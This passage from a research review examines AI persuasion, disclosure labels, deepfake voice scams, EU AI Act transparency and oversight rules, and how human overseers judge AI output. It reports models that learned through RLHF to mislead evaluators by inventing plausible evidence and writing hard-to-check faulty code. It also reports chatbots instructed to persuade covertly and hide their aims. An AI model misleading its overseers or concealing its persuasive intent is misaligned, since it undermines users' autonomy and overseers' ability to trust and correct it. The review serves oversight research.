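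For speech, *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) describes a method that keeps the separate measurements behind a borderline score, so an analyst can see, for example, that two of them disagree. Nobody has tested whether reviewers decide better with this record. The method was also less accurate than a plain detector on the same clips, with an equal error rate of 8.43% compared with 6.71%.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, asked 20 people to rate written explanations of what was wrong with partly fake recordings. When the language model writing the explanations had evidence from a detector as well as the audio, the average rating for how well they were grounded in what listeners could hear rose from 1.75 to 3.75 out of 5. The share of explanations that placed the fault entirely within the fake part of the recording rose from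 5% to 49%. But the raters knew that every clip was fake, and the researchers had kept only clips that their detection models classified correctly. A listener deciding whether to trust a detector's flag would also encounter false alarms, and the researchers found it harder to generate explanations for genuine speech because it has no fault to point to.

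## Does knowing that a message comes from an AI make it less persuasive?

Knowing that a political argument comes from an AI usually doesn't make it much less persuasive. People who learn that an AI wrote the message, or that they are chatting with one, change their opinions about as much as people who see no label. Telling them that the AI is trying to persuade them reduces its influence more. Recognizing that a relative's voice is a clone should help a great deal, because the lie is about who is speaking.

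Most of the experiments in this section measured persuasion, unlike the recognition tests in earlier sections. They compared people's opinions or choices with and without a persuasive message.

### How persuasive AI is in text conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

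| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last row comes from a slightly different model, which puts the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points. When the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

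In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more.

Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

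When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

All of these results come from text, and a voice on the phone might be more or less persuasive. They also come from people who had agreed to a conversation, which matters a lot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use over eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation (0.36). Four in ten people with that version never saw it mention the policy.

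### Labels that name an AI as the author

Hackenburg's participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, and nobody asked them to guess, so those experiments can't show whether recognising the AI would have made it less persuasive. A direct test keeps the message the same and changes only what people learn about its author.

Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest weren't told who wrote it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100.

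Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Support rose by about as much among people who saw the AI label as among people who saw no label (a difference of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the message's effect. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, but that difference could easily be chance.

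This null result is informative because many readers learned something new from the label. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the others were unsure. But the label described the AI as an expert, which a legally required label presumably would not do, and a plainer label might have had a larger effect. Older readers also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

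An AI label adds less in a conversation with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for a fixed position. They chose issues on which an AI had been persuasive in an earlier experiment and told all participants that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

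One group saw no label. A second group first saw a card saying that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. They could not skip the card for ten seconds, and then a banner stayed on the screen throughout the chat. A third group also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and how it would try to persuade them. Their card quoted part of the instructions, including the order not to reveal the goal.

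| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label alone made no measurable difference to how persuasive the message was, and a planned statistical test ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so they had not overlooked it.

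But in every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people who think they are talking to a person find out that they aren't. It does show that people can know from the start that they are talking to an AI and still move 13 points towards its position.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

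Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the shift in people's views by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion on all 60 issues. People who saw the disclosure said they argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They were not noticeably angrier and did not leave sooner. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people resist once they recognise that someone is using tactics on them.

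Some of the reduction may be underreporting, because people who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may not want to admit that it did. The experiment measured opinions only by asking for them immediately after the chat, so it can't distinguish underreporting from real resistance.

A vaguer warning can also reduce persuasion. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that argued against most people's existing views. Before the conversation, some read a short paragraph saying that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. Warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% on average (95% interval 37% to 60%).

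That average may be too high. Orchinik and Rand converted each result to a percentage before combining them. When they combined the results in points instead, the warnings removed about 2.1 points, roughly a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. The 8.4-point estimate is very uncertain, so the safest reading is that the warnings helped but left much of the effect in place.

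In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take. The warning with this detail reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may not need the details of a chatbot's instructions as long as something prompts them to think of it as a persuader. The AI label in the British experiment evidently didn't do that, even though participants knew a campaign was behind the chat.

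The timing of the warning may also matter. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more likely (by 1.55 standard deviations) to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic, but it still shifted their opinions. They may have recognized its aim only after hearing its arguments, whereas the warnings in the other two studies came first. None of the three studies directly compared early and late warnings, so this is only a possible explanation.

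Warnings could also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot was less persuasive in conversations about misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. The treatments that created this impression also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots in general. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust, but they did not test whether it made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

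### Shoppers who did not notice the sales pitch

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people notice when an AI steers their choices. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

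Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others asked a chatbot for recommendations. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
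|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Scores were low mostly because people noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, but about 80% of the books named by the people who did were sponsored.

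The labels and the warning nearly doubled the detection score, but most people still chose a sponsored book. The share who did fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors imply a 95% interval for the change from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat.

It is unclear why a warning had so little effect here when similar warnings had much more in political conversations. A shopper looking for a thriller has no firm opinion to defend and can reasonably take a sponsored book if it sounds good. People are also used to seeing "Sponsored" beside products online. They may have more reason to resist a chatbot that argues about tax policy, because it is trying to change a view they already hold.

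When the chatbot hid its attempts to persuade, fewer people noticed them, but fewer chose a sponsored book. A company may therefore have to give up some influence to avoid detection, as with the chatbots that wrote at human length and speed. Even so, people were almost twice as likely to choose a sponsored book with the covert chatbot as with the search page.

Participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. About a third kept it, and persuasion made no significant difference. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. So most of those who had kept their book stood by their choice, but some evidently felt misled, including people who had seen the labels from the start.

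### When an AI label does reduce persuasion

Some studies have found that AI labels matter. Gallegos and colleagues cite research in which people preferred news, health messages and donation appeals from human authors to those from an AI. Such preferences are an imperfect guide to persuasion, because people can think less of a message and still move towards its conclusion. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research published up to October 2025, describes a study by Teigen and colleagues in which an AI label made political arguments less persuasive.

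*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference. People who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debated it with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and 13 points with the human label.

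That gap may be overstated, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was a person. These people appear to be about a third of everyone given the human label, and nobody in the AI group could be excluded for the same reason. If they were generally more sceptical, leaving them out would have made the human label look more effective than it was. If none of them had changed their minds at all, the average drop across the whole human-label group would have been about 9 points, less than 2 points more than with the AI label. But they did not differ much from the others in age, education or initial belief, so the true gap may well be bigger than that.

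Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had used almost the same method with conspiracy theories of all kinds and found that the label made no meaningful difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people care more about the source when the subject is their health, or because people had become warier of chatbots by the time of the later study. The direction of the effect isn't consistent either. In the 2025 debates between people and GPT-4, those who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards its position.

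Ballot's comparison was also between an AI label and a false human one, so it is better evidence about chatbots that pose as people than about labels on obvious chatbots. A rule against posing as a person could reduce an AI's influence on some subjects even if most labels have no effect. In this experiment, though, the honest label made an accurate correction less persuasive.

### When the source is the lie

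Learning that the voice in a call like Deborah Del Mastro's is a clone is a strong reason to doubt the whole story, but learning that an AI wrote a policy essay is not a strong reason to doubt what the essay says.

A standard rule of probability shows how much the two cases differ:

odds that the call is genuine, after learning that the voice is synthetic = odds before × (share of genuine calls with a synthetic voice / share of scam calls with a synthetic voice)

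Suppose a mother thinks a call is equally likely to be genuine or a scam, and a synthetic voice appears in one in 1,000 genuine calls of this kind and in half of the scams. If she learns that the voice is synthetic, the chance that the call is genuine falls from 50% to 0.2%. Now suppose machines write 40% of accurate essays on tax policy and 50% of inaccurate ones. Learning that a machine wrote an essay lowers the chance that it is accurate only from 50% to 44%.

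The mother can't simply know whether the voice is synthetic, so she might rely on a detector. If it flags 95% of synthetic voices and 5% of real ones, a flag would lower the chance that the call is genuine to about 9%, which should be enough to make her phone her daughter. A result of "human" would raise the chance only to about 65%, partly because half of the scams in this example use a real person's voice.

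It is unclear whether people would act on that knowledge in the middle of a frightening call, and few experiments have studied synthetic voices and persuasion. The scam-call experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, for instance, tested only recognition.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, measured how a synthetic voice's tone influences choices. They played female voices speaking Mandarin to 36 people who were choosing products or answers to questions. An authoritative tone raised the share who chose the promoted answer from 22.7% to 77.3%, and the share who chose the promoted product from 2.9% to 61.7%. Participants often didn't notice the manipulation. The effects are so large that they need confirmation in a bigger sample. The experiment varied only the tone of a synthetic voice, so it doesn't show whether listeners would resist better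 if they knew that a voice was synthetic.

None of those voices belonged to someone the listener loved. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) cites research suggesting that a familiar voice can bring a person to mind even when the listener doesn't consciously identify the speaker. If clones have the same effect, a parent who hears a clone of her child's voice might start to react before considering whether it is real.

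The political experiments are a poor guide to scams, because they mostly measured opinions, while a scammer wants someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conditions in which an AI changed attitudes most were not the ones in which it changed behaviour most. So an AI label's effect on someone's view of drug imports may not predict whether a label would stop her from wiring money.

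### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the duties that bear on synthetic speech and text:

- Companies that provide chatbots and other interactive systems must make sure that people learn from the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
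- Companies that provide generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text must add marks to the output that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes, which include realistic clones of a real person's voice, must disclose this in a way that people can see or hear without special tools.
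- They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. This does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

These duties concern where content comes from. None requires a campaign to say that its chatbot is instructed to change people's minds, the disclosure that made a difference in the British experiment. A campaign could also publish a machine-written article unlabelled if an editor had properly reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require adverts to name their sponsor and explain how they target people. They also point out that a disclosure of purpose is only as reliable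 as the organisation that writes it, so regulators would need to be able to check it.

The deepfake rule covers the case where provenance matters most, but it relies on the person making the fake to disclose it. According to the European Commission, someone who regularly makes money from an activity counts as a professional user, so a habitual scammer would presumably have to announce that the voice is cloned. Scammers won't do that, so a victim's best hope under Article 50 is the hidden mark. It would help only if the scammer used a service that adds one, the mark survived the phone line, and software at the other end checked for it.

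## What does this mean for people who oversee persuasive AI systems?

Some people check AI output as part of their job. Raters score a chatbot's answers so that a company can train it on the scores, and campaign staff approve machine-written letters. They rarely need software to tell them that an AI produced what they are reading. The research on detectors still matters to them, because of an argument with four premises:

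1. The overseer already knows that the output comes from an AI, so a provenance detector adds nothing. The task is to judge whether the output is right and whether it steers people.
2. A persuasive system makes this harder, because its output can be convincing without being correct.
3. The available help is often another AI, so overseers can rely on it too much or too little, as people do with detectors.
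4. Often nobody knows the right answer, so overseers don't find out when they trusted the wrong thing.

If all four hold, an overseer could approve bad output, feel confident about it and never learn of the mistake. Experiments support much of this argument. But overseers have an advantage over someone judging a voice, because they can often look up the facts.

### Knowing the source is not enough

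Raters who score chatbot answers know the source by design, but other overseers may not. A platform's moderators see posts by both people and machines, and a regulator might receive hundreds of letters supporting a product, all written by a single model. It matters who wrote them, because letters from 300 customers are much better evidence than the same number from one chatbot.

Knowing that a message comes from an AI does little to protect an overseer from being persuaded by it. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and it still shifted their opinions, though less if they had also learned its aim. An overseer who can read the system's instructions would see a deliberate attempt to persuade, but not a tendency the system picked up in training.

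Checking for errors is also different from checking for steering. A reviewer could verify every sentence in a campaign letter and approve it even though it leaves out all the evidence on the other side. The experiments below mostly measure whether people accept wrong answers, so they provide little evidence about how well overseers notice one-sided selections of true claims.

### Convincing output that is no more correct

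Many companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If confident prose impresses the raters, the chatbot learns to write confidently.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model with human feedback makes its mistakes harder to catch. They trained small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

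| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong output approved before training | Wrong output approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often overall, but the output was barely more correct. In the first of these setups, they misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

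The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the evaluators thought of. In the question task, the trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently.

The models seem to have misled people because of what their training rewarded. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often. The time limits probably mattered too, since a reader with an hour could check more of the passage. These results don't show how often current chatbots mislead their raters, but any system that learns from the approval of fallible raters has the same incentive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes later research on four oversight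 games, in which overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw became stronger.

A voice detector makes mistakes, but nobody trains it to win its users' agreement. A chatbot trained on ratings may make exactly the mistakes its raters tend to miss, so the detector experiments could understate the danger of overreliance on chatbots.

### When the help is another AI

#### Checking facts

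Google DeepMind researchers call using AI to help people supervise AI "amplified oversight", and they include supervision of systems that outperform the people supervising them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested one form of it. Online participants, who were not professional fact-checkers, judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, quoting evidence and reasoning about it. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as the measure of its confidence.

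The checker was right 87.7% of the time, individual participants 75.1%, and a majority vote of participants 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Letting people decide those sentences, as in the deferral system described earlier for detectors, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

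Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups different parts of the checker's work. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences.

| What people saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
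| The same, plus the checker's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

People relied too much on the checker when they saw its full reasoning and verdicts, even though the interface warned in several places that the checker could mislead them. Seeing only the quoted evidence helped people when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A good quotation can still be useful when the checker has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

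Combining the AI checker with majority votes from people who saw the evidence brought accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, combining the checker with practised participants who had no AI help gave 90.3% accuracy. By then, seeing the evidence no longer measurably improved people's accuracy, and seeing the checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. An organisation that tests an assistant on new staff should therefore test it again after a few months.

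The results for unaided listeners and readers transfer poorly to this task. Someone listening to a voice has little to go on except the sound, while a fact-checker can search for independent evidence. Deborah Del Mastro solved her problem by getting such evidence when she phoned her daughter.

#### Judging debates between AIs

Another proposal, called debate, is to have two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. Supporters hope that a lie will be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

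*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success for AI debate. The AIs could read a science-fiction story, but the human judges could not, and had to choose between two answers to a question about it. The judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% with a debate. These conditions suited debate, because software marked which quotations really came from the story. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Persuasive skill may therefore be less dangerous when an equally skilled opponent can answer.

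Newer experiments used topics that judges already had beliefs about, and recorded their answers before and after. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

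| Experiment | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate in Carro's experiment was statistically significant, but debate's advantage over the single adviser is less certain. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Based on the percentages, there were only about 92 judges in that group and 80 with the adviser, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

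In Rahman's study, judges who began with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when a single AI adviser argued for the wrong one. Those who began with a wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser was correct. Mittal's listeners switched less often when they disagreed with the voice detector, 30% of the time if they had been right and 45% if they had been wrong. The tasks differ, but an AI that argues its case seems to change people's answers far more often than one that only gives a verdict. Detector experiments may therefore underestimate how often a chatbot would change overseers' minds.

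The single adviser failed largely because it was wrong half the time. Calculations from the same results show that judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37% after hearing a wrong one. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would judge better with it than they did with the debate whenever it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate makes most sense when the overseer doesn't know how reliable the adviser is, or suspects that it has learned to sound convincing when it is wrong.

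In Jain's experiment, showing people two opposing cases did not help. Each AI made its case only once, the checker had no training in arguing both sides, and participants had a lot to read. Participants could also search the web, whereas Khan's judges could not read the story, so debate may be most useful when people can't check the facts themselves.

Replacing human judges with weaker AIs would not reliably solve the problem. In Carro and colleagues' tests without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The drop was not quite statistically significant.

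### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these experiments had an answer key, which real overseers often lack. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a review by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), points out that overreliance is harder to detect when people ask for advice on ethics or life choices. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes debates on subjective questions, where the researchers could not calculate judges' accuracy. Even for factual questions, Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to collect as AI systems overtake the experts who would supply them.

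Overseers will find it hard to correct misplaced trust in an assistant if they never find out when it was wrong. They may have little besides its fluency to judge it by.

Still, the premise is too strong if it means overseers can never learn how well they are doing. Many answers can be found but are expensive to get. Wen's answer key for the reading questions, for example, came from several people who had worked without a time limit. An organisation could pay for that kind of checking on a small random sample, even if it can't afford to check everything that way.

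People's confidence may also help indicate when their judgments are right, though relying on it is risky. After Carro's debates, people were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. The results for cloned voices were less encouraging.

A one-sided argument can make people's confidence a less reliable signal. Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between someone's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate but 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than always saying "50%". In Wen's question task, training the model also led people to approve more wrong answers with complete confidence.

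### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the requirement, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

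Being persuasive doesn't by itself make a system high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III covers areas such as education, asylum, criminal proceedings and democratic processes, so a chatbot that recommends novels would probably fall outside it.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

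- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

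The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the law requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible but does not directly regulate it. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and office routine also affect how carefully people check. A regulator would also struggle to prove that someone relied too much on a system if nobody could say what the right decision was.

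Jain's results give another reason for doubt, since people relied too much on the AI checker despite repeated warnings. Showing them only its evidence, without its verdicts, helped more. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. This could turn a duty to warn people into a duty to test how they behave.

Article 14 also mentions overreliance on a system but not underreliance. People can reject good advice too, as those who overruled an accurate lie detector did.

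### Should a person have the final say?

One argument for giving a person the final say is accountability. A court or an injured customer can ask her why she approved an output, and she may have a professional duty to answer. Jain and colleagues add that people have long experience of deciding whom to trust with important decisions and of guarding against bad actors, while an AI checker might one day sabotage the checking. People also have to say what they want in new situations, because an AI can only predict their wishes.

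Another reason is that automatic checks can fail without warning on unfamiliar problems. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activity to spot faulty programs. It had been almost perfect on programs from a model deliberately trained to write faulty ones, but it was little better than guessing on the misleading programs that arose from ordinary training. But human evaluators approved nearly half of the wrong programs in that experiment, so people are not a dependable safeguard against unfamiliar failures either.

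The argument against giving people the final say is that it can make decisions worse. The AI checker made about 236 mistakes on Jain's 1,918 sentences. One person deciding every sentence would make about 330, at the accuracy of practised participants working alone. People with AI help did better than people without it, but they still did not beat the checker when they decided every sentence. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

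Human review can also become a formality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The organisation could then blame the raters for mistakes, even though their review would provide no real check on the AI.

We can resolve part of this dispute by separating the power to overrule a system from the duty to decide every case. Article 14 generally requires the power to overrule. In Jain's most accurate arrangement, people decided only 15% of the sentences. An organisation could use this arrangement and still let people overrule or stop the system at any time. A person should probably decide individual cases when people are better than the checker, or when the question is what people want. Otherwise, requiring people to decide every case may reduce accuracy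 more than it improves safety.

However, when the AI decides the easy cases alone, people never see many of its errors. By our calculation, Jain's best arrangement still made about 167 mistakes, roughly three-quarters of them in sentences that the AI decided alone. An organisation that uses this approach should also have people check a random sample of the AI's confident decisions. In this case, a 5% sample would have contained 82 sentences and about six mistakes.

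#### If people decide

Overseers can use the commit-first design described earlier, judging before they read the AI's argument, but this may not protect them much. Rahman's judges had all answered first, yet when the adviser was wrong, half of those who disagreed with it still gave up a correct answer. Showing evidence without a conclusion has better support, at least for people who are new to a task.

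A second reviewer can help if the two judge separately. In Jain's first round, majority votes were right 5.5 percentage points more often than individuals. The benefit was less clear in Carro's experiments, where individuals were right about 61% of the time after a debate, compared with 62.5% for votes and 65.3% for votes weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate did not help. Two reviewers who read the same persuasive argument may also make the same mistake, which weakens the case for the tiebreaker described earlier. It would be safer for the second reviewer to see only the evidence.

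#### If the AI decides most cases

The organisation needs to know whether the AI is still more accurate when it is more confident, and whether human reviewers are still better than the AI on the cases it passes to them. Both can change as people gain practice and models improve. Jain and colleagues chose their 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so another organisation should set its own threshold using separate material.

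#### Testing with planted errors

An organisation can slip outputs with known mistakes into the normal workload and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between about 67% and 89%. Telling them afterwards which ones they missed gives them some of the feedback that their ordinary work lacks. The test should also include correct outputs that the AI assistant wrongly criticises, because reviewers who reject everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

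Wen's comparison of deliberately faulty programs with naturally misleading ones suggests that planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones, so tests that use them can make reviewers look better than they are. The best test items may be real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed and someone later found.
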